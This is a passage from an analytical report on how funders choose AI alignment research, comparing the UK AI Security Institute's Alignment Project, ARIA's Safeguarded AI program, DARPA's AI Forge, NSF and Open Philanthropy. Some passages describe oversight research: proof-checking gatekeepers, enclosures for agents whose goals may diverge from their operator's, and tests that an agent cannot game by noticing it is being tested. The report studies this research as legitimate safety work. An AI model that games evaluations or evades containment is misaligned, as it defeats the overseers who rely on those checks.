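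The researchers' track records may have made the theory look safer to reviewers. Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs at Yale and MIT, and Stanford employs the leaders of three of the ten projects. Reviewers who could not tell whether a theory would help with future AI could still see that its creators had produced good theory before. This resembles HHMI's practice of judging people, although the Alignment Project's grants pay for defined projects. Relying on track record would not help an unknown theorist with an equally good idea.

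Politics does not seem to have obstructed the fund. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers presented it as a way to build public trust in AI, which they linked to better public services, faster medical scans and new jobs. They did not have to defend individual projects. A fund with "security" in its sponsor's name and large companies among its donors is also harder to mock than a single grant about superhuman machines. The fund has not had a scandal, so its record is weak evidence of how British politicians would react to one.

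### The second round

When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. The institute repeated this on its website and had already told applicants that they could revise a failed proposal and try again. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a later version of the fund's home page, says applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The page gives no reason for the change, but says the institute still expects to run other academic grant programs.

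The first round may have used all the available money. In February the government described £27 million as available for alignment research, with another round to come. According to the later page, the first round alone awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. If so, a second round would have needed new pledges.

Staff time is another possible reason. If each of the 101 shortlisted proposals took five days of a research sponsor's time, the first round used more than two years of one researcher's work, not counting the initial applications or support after the award. By July 2026 Irving and others from the institute's alignment team had moved to Resolution. The institute has not linked the two events, but their departure would still have left it with fewer people to read theoretical proposals. Coefficient Giving's grant gave the departing researchers several times the Alignment Project's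 whole budget.

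## Public agencies that let one manager choose: ARIA's Safeguarded AI and DARPA

The UK AI Security Institute spread £27 million over 60 alignment projects. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also British, set aside £59 million for a single director's plan to make AI safe with mathematical proofs. Like ARPA-E, ARIA leaves each program to a director, a method both agencies took from DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA has also begun to fund work on AI safety.

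### A law that expects failure

The UK Parliament created ARIA in February 2022. Section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets the agency "give particular weight" to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. The government promised ARIA £800 million. In notes on the Act, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (2022) predicted that the agency would achieve only a small fraction of its ambitious goals but would still gain from the failures, for example when scientists pursuing one technology discover another by accident.

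Section 3 sets no limit on how many projects may fail. An ARIA official who has to explain a failed project can cite Section 3, which should lower *k*, the penalty that the official in the earlier example expects for each failure.

The department's notes call for "significant autonomy" for the people who manage programs, but the Act does not guarantee it. The Act lets ARIA delegate any of its functions to a member of staff, so a later chief executive could take that autonomy back without going to Parliament. Directors serve fixed terms, as ARIA explains in *Term-limited by design* (2026), and they can redirect the teams they fund while the work is under way. At ARIA the director may initiate a change to a project's objective, while an NSF grantee who wants to make such a change needs the agency's permission.

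The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a British public body for its records, does not cover ARIA, so a rejected applicant or a journalist has no right under it to see how a director compared proposals. The government also planned to free the agency from ordinary procurement rules, so that it could commission research without a formal tender. According to a House of Lords briefing on the bill, MPs generally welcomed ARIA but questioned its accountability and this exemption in particular.

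ARIA still has outside oversight. The minister responsible for it appoints the chair and most of the outside members of its board, and can remove them on any grounds the minister thinks appropriate. Outside members must outnumber executives on the board. The minister can also demand information from the agency and attach conditions to its funding. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public spending for Parliament, examines ARIA's accounts every year, and Parliament receives the audited accounts and an annual report.

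The minister can order ARIA to stop a project on national security grounds, but the Act gives no power to stop one merely because it sounds foolish. The minister also cannot dissolve ARIA before February 2032, and even then both Houses of Parliament would have to agree. NASA's search for alien radio signals had no comparable protection. But the minister need not give ARIA any particular sum, and Parliament could pass a new Act at any time.

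### Proofs about a model of the world

Safeguarded AI began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years developing the idea. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each plan before anyone carries it out.

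A gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a certificate, which is evidence that the AI's plan meets the specification within the model. For example, an AI might control the frequency of a power grid, which must stay within 0.5 hertz of its target. In the model, the controller halves any error each second, while changes in demand add at most 0.1 hertz. If the error is at most 0.2 hertz now, the controller cuts it to at most 0.1, and demand can bring it back up to no more than 0.2. The same holds for every later second, so the error never exceeds 0.2 hertz and stays within the 0.5 limit.

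That argument covers every pattern of demand the model allows, for as long as the controller runs, which no number of simulations could do. The certificate here is the figure 0.2. In a complicated system, a certificate would be very hard to find but could still be easy to check. An AI could search for one and a small, trusted program could check it, without anyone having to trust the AI. Safeguarded AI also aims to handle chance, with specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

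There were good reasons to think this was unlikely to work. The proof is about a model of the grid, and the real grid may differ. If a power station fails and the disturbance reaches 0.3 hertz, the error can grow from 0.2 to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, which is past the limit even though the proof is correct. Engineers know the physics of a grid and can estimate the worst disturbance. But nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will react to an AI adviser, and a general-purpose AI affects the world largely through its users.

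In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's restated plan of May 2026, current director Nora Ammann concedes a second difficulty, that "proof effort has historically scaled poorly" as systems grow. She says AI can do much of that work. She also cites a precedent, DARPA's HACMS program. Its mathematically verified software, including the core of an operating system, held up when experts tried to break into real machines, among them a crewed helicopter.

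HACMS shows that the method works for software people write to a precise specification, but it is little evidence that the method works for a trained neural network. Ammann accepts that nobody may be able to prove directly that a network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. She would train a second network to propose a certificate and then check the certificate. The program relies on leading AI models to do the work, and she treats whether they will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030" as an open question.

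The gatekeeper plan also depended on others adopting it. A company can sell a chatbot without a certificate, and would probably use a gatekeeper only if its rivals did too or a regulator required it. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

### One conversation, £18 million

Dalrymple divided the program into three parts. The table shows what happened to each, based on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, and Ammann's plan.

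| Part | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Build mathematical languages, software and interfaces for models and proofs | Larger and more ambitious, and fully funded by May |
| Machine learning | Give £18 million to one nonprofit to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled in late 2025, with the money going to tools |
| Applications | Try the method in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials | First projects continue; cybersecurity replaces the second phase |

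In the first of the second part's two phases, ARIA paid up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months, and Dalrymple was to choose one to receive the £18 million. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of them, because he now expected most of the skills he wanted to pay for to appear in commercial models anyway. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls ARIA's chief technology officer asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a single call.

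Few procedures could have moved so much money so fast. A review panel, whose job is to rank proposals, would have found it hard to conclude that the competition was no longer worth holding. The speed hurt the applicants, who had spent months on proposals that nobody would fund, though ARIA had paid for the first phase.

Much less is public about how Dalrymple picked the teams he did fund. They applied to open calls, each for a defined part of his plan. One team, led by the heads of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA describes past calls on its website but doesn't give scores or reasons. Nobody has compared its directors' choices with reviewers' scores, as Goldstein and Kearney did for ARPA-E, and ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law makes such a comparison harder.

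Early in 2026 Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, took over from Dalrymple, who became a technical advisor. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive. Around the same time the program dropped its second round of industrial applications in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA said the original applications were meant to show a safer way to offer advanced AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This made sense only if companies might keep their riskiest models off the open market, and ARIA had concluded that they would not.

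A call for cybersecurity teams closed in July 2026, and by December ARIA was accepting applications continuously and reviewing them every quarter. The chosen teams will work in eight-week cycles, using AI to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, while a separate partner attacks the software. The program ends in late 2027.

ARIA changed the topics it funded but not how it chose them. Discretion alone cannot explain the change, since ARIA had the same discretion when it backed the gatekeeper. Dalrymple's forecast explains it better. He said every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and he had already suggested a formally verified firewall as the program's first demonstration before Ammann replaced him.

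This account comes only from ARIA, which would be unlikely to volunteer that it had also wanted something easier to defend. Verified software for water and power systems is much easier to explain to a minister than a gatekeeper for superhuman AI. The fixed terms may have had the same effect. Dalrymple gave faster feedback as one reason to favour information technology, and a program that ends in 2027 needs early results.

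The program kept spending public money on speculative mathematics when its plan changed, and increased the amount. Researchers in its theory strand are trying to devise one mathematical language for systems that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks, including cases where nobody knows the right probabilities. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work with the 1970 theory behind modern databases.

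ARIA made its main choice of research direction when it hired Dalrymple, before any team applied. A researcher with a different speculative idea, such as a theory of how an AI agent could trust its successor, would have found no call for proposals that covered it. Giving one manager discretion helps that manager's own unusual idea and those close to it. To support a range of such ideas, an agency would need several directors who disagree with each other.

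### DARPA's AI Forge

DARPA has funded formal proof since before ARIA existed. In February 2026 it started CLARA, a program to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that an AI system's conclusions come with logical proofs. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA thinks the usual approach, adding reasoning tools to a language model, provides weak assurance.

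DARPA's larger venture is AI Forge, which it developed with NSF and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 had called for DARPA to lead such a program on interpretability, AI control (ways to make a system reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (resistance to attack). NSF's *AI Forge* lists the same three subjects.

In January 2026 eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The resulting agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 challenges and argues that companies neglect them because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. Because the companies helped choose the challenges, the list may omit problems they would rather outsiders did not study, though nothing in the agenda suggests this.

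Much of DARPA's agenda would be familiar to an alignment researcher. One challenge concerns systems that learn the wrong goal in training, like the delivery robot that looked for lifts. Another is to build secure enclosures for AI agents, on the assumption that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's. A third is to design tests that a capable agent cannot game by noticing that it is being tested. DARPA also wants the work to prepare for controlling more capable future systems.

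Because the purpose is military, interventions must work without slowing a fast mission, and explanations must suit particular personnel. Researchers can study the problem of AI pursuing the wrong goal under these requirements, but they have less reason to ask what goals a very capable AI ought to have.

### A council and a one-year deadline

DARPA as a whole relies on managers to choose projects, but its AI Forge program is closer to the agencies that choose by panel. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the program and passes universities' submissions to a Governing Council. The council decides which teams may pitch in person and then which of them win, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the program's platform. The site lists about a dozen government sponsors, including NSF and the Navy, but not the council's members.

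Other rules narrow the field before the council meets:

- Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, so a small alignment nonprofit could at most join as a subcontractor.
- Each university may submit one five-page abstract per round, with a letter of endorsement from its administration.
- The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project.
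- In the first round a project could cost up to $1.5 million and had to demonstrate its results within 12 months.

The limit of one abstract matters most for unusual ideas. If ten groups at a university want to apply, someone there has to pick one, and a theorist may lose to a colleague with a working prototype. DARPA would then never see the theorist's idea. The theorist would also struggle with the deadline, because a theorem about idealised agents is hard to demonstrate to the council.

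DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it first asked universities about their interest. The first round had closed by late August, when the site still showed no active projects. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for a second round but no winners. The second round also had a fourth subject, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results from systems that know more than any human expert. This is a central problem in overseeing superhuman AI, so the defence agencies' interests have moved somewhat closer to those of alignment researchers.

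In October the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department, listed $40 million alongside AI Forge when describing an agreement with NSF, according to a statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. That would pay for about 26 projects at the first round's maximum, if none of it went to computing or running the forum.

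### The manager and the mission

Safeguarded AI shows that a public agency can put tens of millions of pounds into a proof-based plan that most review panels would probably have marked down as infeasible. The agency could do this because it was free to back one person's idea. But this is only one program, and Parliament designed the agency to take such risks.

AI Forge cannot be used to test the same claim, because a council picks its projects and it has not announced any. It does offer evidence about the effect of an agency's mission. NSF's call with Open Philanthropy ruled out research on defending AI against adversaries. Three years later, NSF joined DARPA in AI Forge, where that research is one of three main subjects. NSF was a public agency both times, but its new partner has a military mission. The spread of attacks on AI may also explain part of the change.

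## Do review rules and fear of failure explain what funders support?

ARIA backed a proof-based plan that most panels would probably have rejected, as one might expect of an agency that relies on a single manager's judgment. This fits the institutional explanation, that procedures and political exposure matter more than funders' views, but one favourable case is weak evidence. The table covers all six alignment cases and omits DARPA's AI Forge because it has not announced any awards.

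| Case | Source of money | Who decides | Where speculative work drops out | What was funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016–2020 | Mainly Good Ventures | Open Philanthropy's staff, later a committee's average vote | Outside reviews were cool, but staff made a grant anyway | $14.6 million in general support |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Mainly Good Ventures | Open Philanthropy's staff | Wording of the call, then a 300-word description | No full list; known grants include experiments and some theory |
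| FTX Future Fund and Good Ventures | One donor or couple each | Regrantors and staff, within limits the donors set | Before applying, for people who knew no regrantor; later, if the donor fails or withdraws | 76 AI grants from the Future Fund by June 2022, many of them small |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy | NSF staff, advised by reviewers | Wording of the call, which required a validation plan | At least 13 projects, mostly on physical systems and general methods |
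| UK Alignment Project | Governments, foundations and AI companies | Institute researchers make a shortlist; a panel and board choose from it | The shortlist, which about 700 proposals missed | 60 projects, including theory from economics and mathematics |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | UK government | One program director, with senior approval | The choice of director, before any call opens | A £59 million plan for mathematical models and proofs |

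In most rows, speculative work never reaches scoring, because no call covers it or its authors do not apply. The Alignment Project's shortlisting and Open Philanthropy's first look at 300-word descriptions are probably the only two stages where staff read and rejected many such proposals. Neither funder has published the number.

### Panels, owners and partners

If review procedures decided which topics get funded, panels would fund less theory than managers who choose alone, public funders would fund less theory than private ones, and co-funded calls would support the kinds of work that the organization running the review usually funds.

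| Expected pattern | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Panels fund less theory than managers | NSF, MIRI, ARIA | Alignment Project, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
| Public funders support less theory than private ones | NSF | Alignment Project, ARIA, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
| Co-funded calls follow whoever runs the review | NSF, Alignment Project | None clearly |

The Future Fund appears nowhere in this table because nobody has sorted its AI grants into theory and experiment.

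The comparison between panels and managers depends on how one classifies the Alignment Project. It had a formal panel, but the institute's own researchers did most of the selecting when they drew up the shortlist. If those researchers count as managers, the Alignment Project fits, as ARIA and MIRI do. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call still does not fit, since its staff needed no panel's approval and listed only one theoretical area out of 21.

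Whether a funder is public explains even less about what it supports. ARIA's £59 million (about $79 million) is more than five times what Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI over four years. The comparison is rough, because ARIA's money also pays for software and industrial trials. But a public agency with a strong fear of failure would have been unlikely to commit that much to one person's idea.

The awards in both co-funded calls seem to reflect who ran the review. NSF's awards went mostly to fields that already define safety by precise specifications, and the Alignment Project's awards resemble the institute's own research agenda. But in each call, the organisation that ran the review also had a large say in the topics, so the effects of its procedure are hard to separate from those of its opinions. The partners may also have agreed with it. CIFAR, the only partner known to have picked its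 own Alignment Project grantees, chose much the same mix of fields.

Funders that changed topics without changing how they chose projects are more informative. ARIA moved from funding work on a gatekeeper for powerful AI to funding verified software, and still left the choice to one director at a time. The UK AI Security Institute has run three grant programs in quick succession. The first, Systemic Safety, chose 20 projects and, according to UK AISI, aims to make society more resilient as AI spreads through markets, hospitals and power grids. The Challenge Fund then paid for security research and the Alignment Project for alignment, using nearly the same steps. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, then sought proposals mainly for experiments on language models, then made its largest AI safety grant to an organisation built around theory. Auditors and legislators gained no power over it during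 that period.

### How strong scoring bias would have to be

A topic may be missing from a funder's awards because few people proposed it, though critics often blame the reviewers. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are speculative, and funds 10 percent of the other 900, or 90 proposals. If speculative proposals succeed half as often, five are funded. They then make up about 5 percent of the 95 awards, compared with 10 percent of the proposals.

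If a share *p* of proposals is speculative and these are funded at *r* times the rate of the others, their share of awards is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). The table uses *p* = 10 percent.

| How often speculative proposals succeed, relative to others | Share of awards |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 10% |
| 0.7 times, the estimated penalty at the European Research Council | 7.2% |
| Half as often | 5.3% |
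| 0.27 times, as in the earlier example of five criteria that a proposal must all pass | 2.9% |
| One eleventh as often | 1% |

If speculative work made up 10 percent of proposals but only 1 percent of awards, it would have to succeed at one eleventh of the rate of other proposals. The estimated penalty at the European Research Council is far smaller, although it concerns applicants' earlier papers, not the proposals themselves. So when a topic nearly disappears from a funder's awards, the wording of the call or a lack of applicants is a more likely cause than scoring alone.

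This argument is weaker when a call for proposals is very competitive, because a modest difference in scores then has a large effect on who wins. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10 percent of ordinary proposals are funded. Speculative proposals would be funded half as often if their average score were about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and one eleventh as often if it were about 1.1 standard deviations lower. If a standard deviation is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, the larger gap is about 1.6 points. Boudreau and colleagues estimated a gap of 2.7 points between the least and the most novel proposals at the medical school they studied, so a gap of 1.6 points is possible.

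Moderate effects can also combine. If the call's wording puts off four in five of the speculative researchers, only 20 of the 100 apply. If those 20 succeed half as often as other applicants, one of them wins an award alongside 90 others, and speculative work makes up about 1 percent of awards. Someone who saw only the awards might think the panel had a huge bias rather than a fairly ordinary one.

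Short lists of awards cannot show whether reviewers disfavor speculative proposals. If 10 percent of proposals to NSF's program had been speculative and reviewers had funded them at the same rate as the rest, the chance that none of the 13 known awards went to one would still have been about 25 percent. If reviewers had funded them at half that rate, the chance would have been about 50 percent.

### What funders believe about AI

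Funders disagree less about the danger than their choices of topic suggest. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that many current safety techniques would probably break down as AI improves. UK AISI gave the same reason for setting up the Alignment Project, but its call left much more room for theory. Funders who expect present methods to fail can still choose different topics, depending on how soon they expect powerful AI and whether they think theorists can finish anything useful by then.

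The strongest evidence that funders' beliefs affect what they support comes from changes over time. ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition because its director expected companies to build most of what it would have paid for. Coefficient Giving funded Resolution after coming to think that AI could speed up mathematical work. Neither decision followed a change in audit rules or a political attack. But other things changed at about the same time, including who was available to run a large theory organisation.

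The beliefs of Open Philanthropy and its technical advisors also shaped the 2025 call. Open Philanthropy gave "transformative AI on the horizon" as a reason for spending more and drew up its list of research areas with the advisors. A funder whose advisors all do experiments could end up with a list of experimental topics even if none of its procedures penalised theory. But the advisors may have chosen experiments because they found the arguments for them convincing, and an outsider who sees only the list cannot tell whether they did so or simply favoured the kind of work they were used to.

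### Legal mission

A public agency can spend money only on what its governing law allows. That limit differs from fear of failure, because an official could take great risks within it. DARPA's defence mission, for example, evidently shaped what AI Forge asks for.

The missions of NSF and the UK institute are too broad to explain much about what they fund. NSF routinely attaches to its awards the sentence that the award "reflects NSF's statutory mission", as in one notice copied on GrantEngine, and could equally have attached it to a grant on logical uncertainty. The Challenge Fund asks for research that fits the institute's remit, as the Alignment Project did, yet the two funded quite different subjects.

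### The supply of researchers

The Alignment Project received 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI, and the winning projects are spread over eight countries. These figures are weak evidence about the supply of alignment theorists, because the institute had written questions for economists, statisticians and others who had never worked on alignment.

The supply of researchers also depends on what funders did earlier. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that many researchers had switched into safety research over the previous few years, and encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply. Within a few months, a funder can only work with existing researchers, but if it funds no work on a topic for ten years, it contributes to a shortage of specialists.

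Some funders lack people to judge proposals. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers. One grant supports a Berkeley researcher who is trying to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it lacked the capacity to evaluate an open competition, so it considered only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. A theorist unknown to those experts would therefore not be considered, even if FAR.AI wanted to fund theory.

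### Reputation

A funder may worry about its reputation, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016 when it considered how a large grant to MIRI would look, and as Moskovitz did in 2024. This concern resembles political exposure closely enough to partly support the institutional explanation. But the simple version of that explanation, in which agencies are timid and foundations are bold, does not predict it in a private donor with no auditor.

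Funders who rely on track records, as several seem to have done with theorists, may appear open to theory in general when they are mainly willing to fund well-known theorists.

A funder can measure how applicants' identities affect review by hiding them. NIH did this in the 2021 round of its Transformative Research Award, a program for unusually risky biomedical projects. Applicants left their identities out, and reviewers learned them only in the final phase. Tinkle, Han and colleagues (2022) evaluated the change for NIH in *TRA Evaluation of the Anonymized Review of the FY2020 Transformative Research Award*. No alignment funder is known to have tried anything similar.

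### Leaving a topic to others

A funder may think a topic is important and still not support it because someone else does. The institute said it chose its alignment topics partly because others neglected them, and its Challenge Fund is for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". According to MATS, Coefficient Giving's technical staff assess importance, tractability and neglectedness, which is how little others are already doing.

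If funders divide the work like this, each one's awards will look biased when viewed alone, even though together they cover the field well. NSF could pay for verified control systems, Open Philanthropy for experiments on language models, and the British institute for theory, without any of them disliking the others' topics. The timing is consistent with this in one case, since the institute's agenda came out after Open Philanthropy's.

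Funders can divide the work only if they know what the others support, and not all of them publish full lists. Each funder can also leave a topic to the others, so that none of them supports it. No funder is known to have issued an open call for work on logical uncertainty between 2023 and 2026. Open Philanthropy had a reason to invite such work because it was neglected, but its doubts about the work's tractability and about its own expertise outweighed that.

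### Why stated reasons can mislead

Most of this evidence comes from funders' own explanations. Funders write calls for proposals before any proposals arrive, so a call can help explain what they invited but not what they then picked. Calls are also partly meant to attract applicants. UK AISI told applicants it had no preference between theory and experiment, but a fund hoping for many applications would say that whatever its preference.

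Officials who feared ridicule would probably not say so. NSF's press release on its 2023 awards quoted its director on studying how to "guarantee" the safety of AI. The quotation doesn't show whether he believed guarantees were the right goal or found them the easiest goal to defend in public.

A funder's first explanation can omit a lot. Good Ventures' 2024 announcement gave the least awkward of its reasons, and Moskovitz gave several others only in the online discussion.

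Open Philanthropy and UK AISI both admitted that their staff's expertise had shaped how they presented their topics, which probably affects who feels invited to apply. These admissions are more credible because they make the funders look worse.

### A second look at proposals NIH rejected

One funder has re-examined another's rejections, though in biomedicine, not alignment. NIH started the Transformative Research Award in 2009 because it thought it was funding too little high-risk research. The program received roughly 150 to 300 proposals a year and funded 8 to 12. In October 2016, NIH agreed to tell that year's rejected applicants that they could send the same proposals to Open Philanthropy, along with any notes from NIH's reviewers. Within three weeks, 120 did so, more than half of the original applicants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH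 Transformative Research Award RFP*.

Four reviewers each read all 120 abstracts and dropped about 40 percent. They wrote detailed evaluations of the remaining 73, spending three to four hours on each, and most proposals got two evaluations. After further discussion, outside reviews and rough estimates of impact, Open Philanthropy funded four projects for $10.8 million. The largest grant, $6.4 million, paid for a trial of a preventive cancer vaccine in 800 healthy pet dogs.

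Open Philanthropy's team found "very little correlation" between its judgements and NIH's. At NIH, a board of 12 to 15 scientists had first chosen which proposals to send to specialists. Of the 73 proposals Open Philanthropy kept after its own first cut, 44 percent had passed that stage at NIH, compared with about half of those it dropped. With so few proposals, the difference between these rates could be off by about 18 percentage points either way, so the two funders may still have agreed to some extent.

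The pool also left out NIH's 12 winners, so the comparison could not show whether the two funders agreed about the best proposals. The team later rated the winners' public abstracts blind, giving them an average of 3.6 out of 5. All 12 would have passed Open Philanthropy's first cut, and none was rated low by more than one member. So the two funders agreed more about the best proposals than the comparison of rejected ones suggests.

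Heather Youngs, one of the four reviewers, explained the disagreement in *Our ‘Second Chance’ Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* (2017). She wrote that NIH wanted research that might overturn a scientific paradigm, while her team wanted the largest humanitarian benefit. Her explanation counts against the institutional one because it attributes the disagreement to the funders' values rather than their selection processes. But nobody sent the proposals to a second NIH panel, which might have disagreed with the first just as often.

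The result on novelty is more directly relevant to alignment. The team had expected bold proposals but found many of them fairly conventional, about as novel as those in an ordinary competition. Youngs guessed that applicants had toned down their ideas to get past a panel. If she is right, NIH's procedure had its main effect before reviewers scored any proposals, and another funder would find few of the missing ideas among the rejections. Her guess is hard to check because some applicants may not have had bolder ideas.

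Open Philanthropy, a private funder free to choose as it liked, set out to test whether high-risk research is underfunded. It funded 3 percent of the proposals it received, while NIH's public panel had funded at least 5 percent of its applicants that year. However, Open Philanthropy was choosing from what remained after NIH had taken 12 of the best proposals, and Coefficient Giving notes that some of those it did not fund interested the team scientifically but did not meet its other criteria.

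The process took about a year, and the written evaluations alone could have taken up to 500 hours of staff time. NIH's program still exists, so a foundation could repeat the exercise next year. The latest call, which NIH (2026) posted in June, closed on September 3 and was for projects starting in July 2027 at the earliest.

### The data alignment funders could release

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could read the proposals and anonymized reviews for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, so they may already have the material for a similar second look. The result would help separate the explanations. If they liked speculative proposals that NSF's reviewers had scored poorly, the panel would be a likely cause. If they agreed with the reviewers, shared beliefs would explain the awards better. If they found hardly any speculative proposals, scoring could not be the main reason, and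 the next things to examine would be the call's wording and the researchers who never applied. To publish anything, they would probably need the applicants' consent, which NIH's applicants gave by resubmitting their own proposals.

The Alignment Project may have scores from two funders for some proposals, because its rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI also encouraged people it had rejected from Systemic Safety and the Challenge Fund to apply to the Alignment Project. If some submitted much the same idea, UK AISI has records of how it fared under a different call with similar rules. It has published none of these scores. It also gives unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so unlike NIH's applicants, they have no reviews to pass to another funder.

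None of these records covers people who read a call and decided not to apply. A funder would have to ask them, for example by surveying everyone who attended an information webinar or started an application but didn't finish it. Kempner's survey on political attacks could serve as a model. No alignment funder is known to have run such a survey.
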